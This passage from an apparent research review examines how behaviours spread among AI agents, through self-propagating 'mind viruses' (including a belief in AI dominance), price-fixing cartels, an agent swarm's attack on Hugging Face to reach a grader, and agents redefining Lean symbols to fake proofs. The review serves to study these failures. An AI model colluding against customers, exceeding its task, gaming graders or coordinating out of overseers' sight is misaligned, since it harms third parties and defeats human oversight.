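Papadopoulos and colleagues studied mind viruses, which they define as ideas or goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. In their first setup, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One began with instructions to hold and spread an idea, and could only send direct messages. The other five could edit files, run programs, message each other and write to memory files.

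At the end, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one last chance to update its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clearly advocating the idea, counted as adoption. This standard excludes agents that merely discussed the idea, but it can miss agents that don't write things down. DeepSeek V3.2 recorded nothing about AI welfare, which the researchers mostly attribute to a lack of capability.

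Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A love of whales did spread among Haiku agents, which abandoned their project so they could design software for translating whale calls. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent to hold it could message only one teammate, because that agent had to persuade the teammate before the idea could spread further.

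The second setup was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. After each meeting, the agents lost their context and kept only their files. The number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that an idea passes on in one meeting. For ideas that told agents to carry out some action, p depended greatly on where an agent had saved the idea. Agents passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in the file the system loads into their instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. Growth would take two meetings per agent in the first case and about six in the second. Agents that had saved the idea elsewhere usually failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions might therefore slow the spread considerably.

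The ideas also changed as they spread. One message about AI rights gradually lost its references to rights and kept only a "Chain of Minds" that agents should continue. Another, about American dominance, became a document about the agents' dependence on a type of computer system. Some of these diluted versions spread as well as the originals, so a monitor that searched for the original idea could miss them.

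Resistance varied by model and by idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the ideas about actions, removed them from its own instructions, and warned the next agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the belief in AI dominance. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Papadopoulos and colleagues had refined the ideas until they spread well on Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5. They tested the models separately, but they expect an idea would have more trouble staying intact in a population of different models.

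The brief warning that made agents in the chain almost immune described "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". The researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome the warning, but it still worked. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea, so the protection also spread, like the cures for infectious jailbreaks. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule but often copied cheats anyway. This may be because agents are more suspicious of instructions to copy a message than of a teammate's working code, which looks useful.

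Outside the laboratory, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempted mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Ideas that relied only on posts also failed to spread in their own simulated social network. Agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message, much as honest solutions dilute cheating ones.

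### Influence without visible content

Agents can also influence each other through text that seems meaningless. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) instructed one agent to favor a three-digit number that its model associated with a particular animal. That agent talked to a second, which talked to a third, and so on through a chain of six. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked each agent to name its favorite animal.

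The preference weakened as it passed down the chain. When the numbers were linked to lions, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as after conversations about random numbers. The second agent named them 6 times as often, and the sixth twice as often. At the end of the chain, the effect was statistically clear for only three of ten animals. This influence faded even though every agent ran on the same model, whereas mind viruses often kept spreading at a steady rate over many meetings.

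Weckbecker and colleagues found a small effect on honesty. They selected some numbers that made a Qwen model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and others that made it less accurate. The average difference in accuracy was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. Telling the model to behave badly lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

Using a mix of models should be a strong defense against the spread of an animal preference, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to a model. Weckbecker and colleagues point out that agents on other models might come to favor the number without acquiring the preference, though they tested only chains in which every agent ran the same model. Those agents could still pass the number to an agent whose model links it to the animal. Testing them alone would show no change in their favorite animal,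 even if they were helping to spread the preference.

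## Price fixing and other collusion among AI agents

Collusion is coordination among agents against the interests of those they serve or of third parties. The OpenAI agents' coordinated attack on Hugging Face is one example, but most experiments on collusion concern prices. Agents that sell in the same market can influence each other through prices alone. If they all end up charging high prices, their customers pay too much even though each agent has done what its owner asked.

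### Why rivals should undercut each other

In a Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time and customers favor the cheapest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, used a simple version with three sellers, each of which pays 10 for the product. The seller with the lowest price makes the only sale in each round, and sellers that tie for the lowest price split the profit. Under these rules, for example:

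| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| All three charge 16 | 2 each |
| One charges 15, the others 16 | 5 for the cheapest, nothing for the others |
| All three charge 11 | 0.33 each |

A seller that expects its rivals to charge 16 should charge 15. The rivals should then charge 14, and so on. If prices are whole numbers, the undercutting stops at 11, because a sale at 10 earns nothing. All three sellers would earn six times as much by staying at 16.

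Repeated play gives sellers a reason to keep the price at 16. Over ten rounds at that price, each seller earns 20. If a seller undercuts in the first round and starts a price war that holds everyone at 11 for the other nine, it earns only 5 + 9 × 0.33, or about 8. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, at least until the last round, when it is too late to retaliate.

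*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. They seemed to do this partly to avoid price wars, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions strongly affected how high prices went.

### Price floors among Claude agents

Anthropic placed three to eight Claude agents in a Bertrand game, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding in the first round, with one writing that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

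Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Competition can also lead sellers to match prices, at a level close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. An older experiment, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), reports price levels. In a market where the competitive price was 6 and the cartel price 8, two GPT-4 agents settled at about 7 without communication and very close to 8 with it.

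Letting AI agents communicate doesn't always lead to collusion. Huang and colleagues let their three sellers message each other, and counted a run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions further added a patient, reward-seeking persona. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between zero and three about one time in six, so the persona's effect is uncertain.

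### Three routes to the same high price

Anthropic's agents could have arrived at high prices in three ways. Each agent may have worked out by itself that a price war would hurt it. The agents may have made identical choices because they all ran on Claude, much as 18 agents once picked the same name for a code branch. Or one agent's proposal may have changed what the others did, which is the only one of the three that counts as contagion.

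The message about price wars came in the first round, so at least one agent had the idea early. That fits with the agents reasoning independently, but the others might still have undercut if nobody had proposed a price floor. Making identical choices doesn't always help agents, either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

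An experiment could distinguish the three routes by placing an agent among scripted rivals and randomly assigning it to see nothing of them, only their prices, or their prices and a proposal for a price floor. If agents that see nothing charge just as much as the rest, influence isn't needed to explain the high price. If only agents that read the proposal charge more, the cause is contagion. To separate reasoning from shared habit, the researcher could change the product's cost or customers' demand. An agent that reasoned its way to a price should then change it, but one acting from habit might not.

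It would also help to record the price each agent intends to charge before it reads any messages. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure in other repeated games. They recorded an agent's private intention, public announcement and final action separately to find out whether it had planned to break its word.

Nobody seems to have run the full pricing experiment, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides part of the answer. Four firms sold slightly different products for 200 rounds and could communicate only through prices. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and the firms' combined profit would have been highest at 2.05. The firms' agents ran on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each company's service allowed.

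In the first round, before any agent had seen what its rivals did, all 220 Gemini firms charged 3.00 and all 220 Claude firms charged 2.50. Reasoning about profit can't fully explain these prices, because the agents didn't know how demand worked and 3.00 was far too high. If all four firms in a market charge that much, each earns less than half of the competitive profit. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets still stayed at 3.00 to the end, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The agents' identical choices are enough to explain the high price in those markets.

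### When several companies' models share a market

Lee also ran markets that combined two firms on one model with two on another, and markets with one firm on each of the four models. There were 20 runs of each combination. The table shows the average price that each model charged in the last 50 rounds, depending on which models it shared the market with:

| Model | Only its own copies | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four models |
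|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | – | 2.09 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 2.07 | – | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.53 | – | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.63 | – | 1.36 |

DeepSeek firms charged more when they shared a market with Gemini firms than when they competed only with their own copies, while Claude firms charged less when they shared a market with DeepSeek or GPT firms. Lee chose which models shared each market, so selection can't explain these differences. Models from different companies seem to affect each other's prices, raising them in some pairings and lowering them in others.

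Ordinary competition may explain some of this, since any seller can profitably charge more when its rivals do, but it doesn't explain the DeepSeek firms' price of 1.79 alongside Gemini. If every firm charged the averages in the table, Lee's demand formula implies that a DeepSeek firm could raise its profit in that round from about 0.20 to 0.26 by cutting its price to 1.51. The DeepSeek firms were passing up an immediate gain, as a colluding seller would. This is a rough check, because the averages combine runs that settled at very different prices.

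To measure collusion, Lee used an index of profit that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the level the firms could reach by acting as a single monopoly:

| Models in the market | Mixed market | Average of their uniform markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
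| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixing made no statistically clear difference overall, with an average of 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones. Markets with two Gemini firms tended to be more collusive than expected. Gemini firms started with the highest prices and stopped cutting them after about 30 rounds, while market prices were still high. Markets with all four models were less collusive, and half of them ended near the competitive profit. This lower collusion with all four models is the best-supported effect of mixing in the experiment, but after correction for the number of comparisons it is significant on only one of Lee's two tests. None of the effects for pairs of models is significant after correction.

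A low score doesn't always mean low prices. All-GPT markets scored −0.15 because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

It's also debatable whether all the high prices Lee found were collusion. Huang and colleagues' definition of collusion requires sellers to deter undercutting by responding to it. Once a market had settled, Gemini firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. DeepSeek firms could charge 6 cents less than their Gemini rivals and keep the extra profit. The high prices may have lasted because some models stopped reacting, not because the threat of a price war deterred undercutting.

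Lee also describes instability as contagious, because prices settled in only 11 of 100 markets with GPT firms, compared with 102 of 120 without them. But Lee counted a market as unsettled if any firm kept changing its price, so the GPT firms could have produced this result without affecting other firms.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing models from different companies had little effect on how severely they colluded. It simulated a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The two sellers ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each could make several products, and they colluded by dividing the products between them. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most severe collusion, same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and mixed pairs averaged 3.22.

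A written ban on collusion barely helped, lowering the average across all pairs from 3.10 to 3.02. A system that monitored the market and imposed fines and suspensions lowered the average to 1.82 and worked about as well for mixed pairs as for uniform ones.

Two papers give reasons to expect variety to help more than this. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) argues that sellers who all use the same model share a hidden preference that can push their prices up together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between sellers weaken collusion. Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent had only immediate profit as its goal, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced the increase (to 21%), because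 the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. These differences in goals, data or size may matter more than which company made the model.

How an operator connects a model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when competing with copies of themselves if they saw the full price history, including rivals' prices, and set one price every round. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing less often moved toward the competitive level. Hiding rivals' prices may have removed a way for the agents to influence each other, but the two setups differed in too many respects to be sure.

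These studies suggest that collusion is about as common on average in markets that mix companies' models as in uniform ones, though particular combinations can strengthen or weaken it. The evidence is thin because only two studies, one by Lee and one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, compared the two kinds of market directly, and both used small or fast models that may behave differently from the most capable ones.

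### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

More capable models have also formed cartels with other companies' models. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location, and each tries to make as much money as possible. Claude World, a website about Claude, reports that Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel and recruited all three of its competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro.

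In a later round, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026) reports that Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15 for drinks that cost the agents $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 later broke 11 agreements.

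Sol's proposal clearly changed what the other agents said, but its effect on prices is less certain. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents for collusion, checks for collusive actions because talk about colluding isn't enough to establish collusion. An agent that agrees to a price floor and then undercuts it deceives its rivals, but its customers may pay less as a result. The Arena reports also don't compare these results with those of the same models in the same market without email, so they can't show how much the agreements raised prices.

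Models differ in how readily they suggest a cartel. In a round with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Training seems to explain some of this. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the cartels and lies of earlier Claude models to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors.

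### Alliances over a shared resource

Agents can also collude to keep a rival from using a resource they all need. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each needed 10 hours on a single graphics processor, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

Agent A went first, B second and C last. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and C usually returned the favor. "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance," C wrote in one log. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish. An $80 fee made the alliance temporary and reduced these failures.

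A never used the move to help B, but this is weak evidence of hostility, since B was already next. C's response is better evidence that one agent's action can change how another acts. C was repaying the agent that had helped it, which looks like the friendly counterpart of retaliation.

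## How cheating spread through two large groups of agents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 14 of 100 agents cheated on math problems by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Nobody set up either case to study contagion, so neither has a control group. But both left detailed records of what the agents read, wrote and did, which help weigh peer influence against other explanations.

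### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some tasks may have no solution.

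Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the main message board to an agent that had decided its task was impossible. On July 8, that agent noticed signs of other agents in a software service they all used and left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

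The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the answers, but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. This mistake spread through the board, and agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records showing how the grader worked.

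On the morning of July 11, one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed on the board that it worked. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

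### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other test runs | 89 |
| Getting access or tools that agents could share | 66 |
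| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, some of which ran on the same model.

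Helping peers comes last in the table, but the agents often made sacrifices to help each other. They shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own tasks fail. One agent wanted to keep its remaining time, but a peer reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent seems to have gone ahead. But many volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they may have thought they were giving up very little.

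Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because nobody had authorized its next step. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and OpenAI reports that the agent took this as authorization. The first agent cited its peers' example, while the second was closer to obeying an order. Orders were common on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent.

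Some agents refused to take part, and sometimes they restrained each other. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

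### What peers added to the attack

Impossible tasks gave many agents the same strong reason to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and controls it uses in its products. It later found in a test that its usual setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These conditions explain why many agents were looking for a way to cheat before they met any other agents.

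The board also attracted agents that were already inclined to cheat, as Anderson suspected. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to take part if it had a harder task or could reason for longer. If the company launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them reached the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents that had already spent hours on the board, and is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do on first seeing it.

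Training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and communicate through an official tool. The company believes this habit carried over to situations without the tool, and that training then reinforced it when agents improvised ways to communicate. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar incident in June, when agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, where they shared answers to a web search task. Clem Delangue, the CEO of Hugging Face, says in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that collaboration between agents is a trend across the industry.

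The history of the boards supports this explanation. Agents had used an earlier board until OpenAI erased it on July 6. Two days later, agents started at least two new ones, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the other. The agents that started them couldn't have been copying the old messages, which no longer existed, so the idea more likely came from training, the situation, or both.

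But these three explanations don't account for the sudden change on July 11. The agents on the board had the same training and the same kind of tasks as the day before, but now they had learned that a peer's method worked, and within hours most of them had joined the attack. This is good evidence of peer influence, even without a control group. It doesn't show that the agents joined because others were doing it, since the news also gave them a method that most would not have found alone, and some had orders as well.

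The spread of a harmless habit gives a clearer example of copying. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at a peer's mailbox and decided to adopt the convention, which is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have mistaken the second one for a copy of the first.

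Some habits outlasted the agents that started them. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But agents that found the board after July 13 adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier group had developed to prevent impersonation. They could learn it without the agents that invented it because the board kept a record of the method.

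### The DeepMind research swarm

The DeepMind researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some conjectures were simple, and others were unsolved. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, where the system saved every proof that the grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited cheating and said that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit.

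In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. The grader accepted the result because the conjecture's wording hadn't changed. Other agents came across these false proofs while searching the library for useful techniques, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Within 27 minutes, the group had falsely solved the remaining 34 problems.

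The researchers divided the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned peers or complained |
| Unaware solvers | 62 | Worked on real proofs until no problems were left |

The headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the trick was, because most agents never noticed it. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated, but most refused to. The trick might have spread further if more problems had been left to solve. In the test by Hu and colleagues that used examples from Qwen, Gemini 3.1 Pro had cheated in about three quarters of its submissions. That test had no rule against cheating, which may explain part of the difference, although the 37% is a share of agents and the three quarters is a share of submissions.

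All 100 agents had a reason to cheat, because they faced the same flawed grader and the problems left after the first hour were probably the hardest. But the flaw had been there from the start, and the first 37 solutions were genuine. About a dozen other agents used the trick soon after it appeared in the library. A few might have found it on their own, but it's unlikely that all of them did within the same half hour.

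Selection is a weaker explanation here than in the OpenAI case. The researchers put all the agents in the same environment, so agents could find each other without looking for a way to cheat, although those that searched the library more often were more likely to see the false proofs. The agents' cooperation is also easy to explain, because the researchers had told them to collaborate. This helps explain how the trick spread, but not why some agents used it while others protested, even though they all ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

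### What moved the converts

The five converts are the best evidence of peer influence because they changed their behavior after seeing what their peers did. The exploiters may have been willing to cheat all along and only needed a method.

Some agents changed their minds about the rule after they saw false proofs pass the grader and enter the library without penalty. One concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". This fits the permission explanation, as does Vaid's finding that agents copied a teammate's cheat most readily when the system had accepted it.

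Competition also contributed, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so each cheat left less for honest agents to work on. Clark reports that some agents gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to peers that had put in a fraction of the effort. One agent that had started cheating saw the problems disappearing and decided it had to cheat faster.

This pressure differs from copying, because even an agent that had known the trick from the beginning would have had more reason to use it once others were taking all the problems. The researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the experiment with problems that stay open after the first solution. If agents that initially refuse still go on to cheat, the lack of punishment is probably enough to change their minds. If they stay honest, competition was probably the main cause. The Next Web reports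 that the cheating recurred in independent runs, so this experiment should be feasible.

### Why the whistleblowers failed

The whistleblowers did a lot to stop the cheating. One, called prover-beta, checked the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake and announced that it would stop working until the organizers restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and reported the flaw. A third demanded that the organizers revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Even some of the converts submitted reports explaining how to fix the grader.

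None of this helped, because the whistleblowers couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize the agent that had submitted it. They could send complaints to what they thought was a line to the organizers, but nobody read them until the run ended. The false proofs also spread very quickly, and the system had already accepted them. In Vaid's experiments, warnings had much less effect once a cheat was labeled "accepted".

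A public warning can also teach other agents how to cheat. Prover-rho's post named the kind of trick the cheaters were using. It did no further damage because no problems were left, but an earlier warning with the same detail might have led more agents to cheat. A private report would avoid this risk if someone were there to read it.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that fixing the grader would not be enough, because agents will keep finding new flaws. They recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes and penalizing repeated offenses more heavily. They also argue against cutting off communication, because the whistleblowers discovered the fraud in the same library through which it had spread.

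Almost a quarter of the DeepMind agents protested, while none of the OpenAI agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human. This is poor evidence that Gemini is the more honest model, because the DeepMind agents had an obvious place to send complaints, a direct rule against cheating and many problems they could solve honestly. The OpenAI agents on the board mostly had tasks that no model had solved, and at least some saw no way to report what was happening.

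### What the cases show about different models

Every DeepMind agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both models in the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, so neither case shows that cheating can pass from one company's models to another's. The cases fit the argument that agents running on the same model are likely to fail together, but they can't show whether a mixed group would have done better.

OpenAI's two models may have joined the attack at different rates. A search for transcripts of agents that had used the board found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol agents made up 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of the 122 joined the attack (29%), compared with about 665 of the 1,074 (62%). This estimate is very rough. The two models may also have had different amounts of time or different tasks, so the gap may not reflect how easily each was influenced.

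A board like this might not work as well for agents from different companies. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack necessary context. They suggest this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. An agent from another company might not have understood the first request for help, but the experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest it could probably still have used working code or clear instructions.

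*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, tested models from two companies, but its main examples of agents influencing each other involved copies of the same model, because each model's agents had their own chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one server. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

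One of these examples shows how an unsafe rule could spread between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash, a Kimi agent, to keep a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, and then added harmful instructions to it. Ash sometimes followed them and shared the link with other agents without being asked. But this doesn't show that those agents changed their behavior.

Caution spread between the two Claude agents, at least for a while. A different researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in the future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it once the conversation left its context.

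## Whether safety tests of single models carry over to mixed populations

Testing a model alone could help predict its behavior among peers in three ways. Its rate of misconduct might carry over, so that a model that cheats in 5% of solo tests also cheats about 5% of the time in a group. Even if rates change, the ranking of models might stay the same, which would let an operator choose the safest one. A weaker prediction is whether a given kind of peer will make the model behave better or worse. The evidence so far is poor for rates and mixed for rankings. The direction of change is easier to predict, but only if the tester knows what the peers will do.

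### What one accepted cheat did to three models

In Experiment 16, Vaid gave three OpenAI models problems with a faulty test and varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared file. Each figure comes from 78 agents:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

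Cheating rates from single-model tests didn't carry over. GPT-4.1 cheated more than nine times as often once it could see a single accepted cheat. A tester can't correct for this by applying the same adjustment to every model. Seeing the accepted cheat multiplied Luna's odds of cheating by about 30. Applying that factor to the other models would predict cheating rates of 86% for Terra and 75% for GPT-4.1, but the actual rates were 58% and 86%.

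The ranking held up only in part: Luna cheated most in every condition, but Terra and GPT-4.1 changed places. In the first column, about 13 Terra agents cheated against 7 GPT-4.1 agents. That difference could easily be chance, so the two models may have started out level. The gap of 28 percentage points after one accepted cheat is much too large to be chance. An operator could not have told from the first column that GPT-4.1 was so much easier to influence into cheating.

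Exposure to an accepted cheat increased cheating in all three models, though Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at zero in a related experiment. Other kinds of exposure can reduce rule-breaking. The purchasing chatbots that Okamoto and colleagues tested followed a rule more often after reading that another office had broken it and paid a fine, and Grok agents broke fewer rules in the mixed town of Emergence World than among their own copies. To predict whether a model will behave better or worse in a mixed population, a tester has to know what its peers do and what happens to them afterward.

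Experiment 16 probably understates the problem because it had no condition in which a model worked alone. Even the agents in the first column worked in a team setting with a shared file. Only 7% of lone Luna agents cheated in Experiment 1, compared with 44% of the lone agents in Experiment 3 that had read the sentence about how the system accepts work. These experiments used somewhat different problems, but they suggest that a solo test without the team's instructions would have underestimated Luna's cheating even in an honest team.

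### Testing one model with planted peers

Testing one model at a time with a peer's misconduct already in its context is a remedy that takes fewer resources than running whole groups. Vaid similarly recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see other agents' graded work.

Such planted-peer tests seem to give repeatable results. In Experiment 17, a record with an accepted cheat led 95% of Luna agents, 61% of Terra agents and 86% of GPT-4.1 agents to pass the faulty test, all within three percentage points of the Experiment 16 figures. The tests are also easy to control, since researchers can give every model the same record and randomly choose which agents see it.

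Tests of single models can also show which safeguards work on which model. When Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that the record was just for information barely helped, and 80% still copied. A tester can plant good behavior in the same way. In Experiment 10, after one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 Luna agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning, and 2 when two did.

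The argument against relying on these tests is that a planted record stays the same whatever the model does, whereas in a live group, an agent's output changes what its peers do, and their replies change what it sees next. A test with a planted cheat therefore measures only one step of copying. It can't show that cheating will climb from 11% to 30% of a network over several rounds, as it did in one of Vaid's experiments, unless the tester also knows how many agents read each submission and how often honest work fails. The tests also can't cover conventions that a group invents itself, because testers have no example to plant beforehand.

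Researchers can predict some group behavior by testing single agents. Flint and colleagues did this for the naming game, where an agent could have so few possible memories that the researchers recorded its response to each one. A coding agent's context could contain almost anything, so testers can't try every context. The disagreement is mostly about whether they can guess which text will matter before a real group has produced it.

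### Group failures without a bad example

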